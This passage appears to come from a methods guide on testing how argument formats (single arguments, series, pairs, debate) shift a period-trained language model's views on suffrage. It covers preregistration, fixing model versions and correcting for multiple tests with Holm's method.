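A format is better if its results depend on the content of the arguments rather than their position. The format that shifts the model's answers most is not necessarily the best, since one-sided exposure would usually produce the largest shift because it includes no opposing arguments.

| Format | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Single arguments | Their separate shifts predict the shift from the whole series |
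| Growing series | Some arguments move the model only in combination, whatever their order |
| Pairs | Relevant rebuttals lower support more than irrelevant ones, and the order index is small |
| Debate | The model distinguishes relevant replies from evasive ones better than it does in pairs of the same length |

The effects of the single arguments probably won't add up exactly to the effect of the series. In the example they average +0.60 each, so six would add up to +3.60 and take the model from 0.31 to 0.94. If the series took the model only to 0.60, that would show that the arguments overlap heavily or that later texts have less effect. Either would be a reason to run the series, but a researcher who only wanted to rank the arguments could still test them singly if both methods gave the same order.

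The debate format has to pass the hardest test. In each excerpt, the researcher replaces one speaker's answer with an evasive answer from elsewhere in the same debate, and makes a matching change to the pair. If the model detects the evasion equally well in both formats, the pair is preferable because it is easier to assemble and can be presented in both orders.

### What to fix before the first run

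Running a language model costs little, so a researcher can try dozens of prompts and keep the one that gives an interesting answer. Lin therefore recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the results. For this experiment, the plan should contain the excerpts, the questions, the headings and the exact layout of the prompt, including punctuation, because a study Lin cites found that modern models' moral answers can change when a label changes from "Case 1" to "(A)".

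The plan should also name the model version. The first version of TypewriterLM produced the leaked answer about the Civil Rights Act, and Luo and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly with the second. The experiment would be worth repeating on the 1913 version of Ranke-4B, but two models are too few to support a general claim about period-trained models. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as descriptive.

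The researcher must also decide which contrast matters most. Lin suggests choosing a small set of primary tests and correcting for the extra chances of a false positive, for example with Holm's method. With four tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. The lowest p-value a sign test can give is 0.031 with six pairs and 0.008 with eight, so six pairs are too few to meet that threshold. With only six pairs, the researcher should name the two-sided shift as the single primary test and report the other three contrasts as exploratory.

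Any practice runs should use texts on other subjects, perhaps temperance or factory hours, so that nobody can keep adjusting the prompt until the suffragist arguments score higher. The researcher should set the number of pairs in the plan and not add more after seeing the scores. Lin also asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned.
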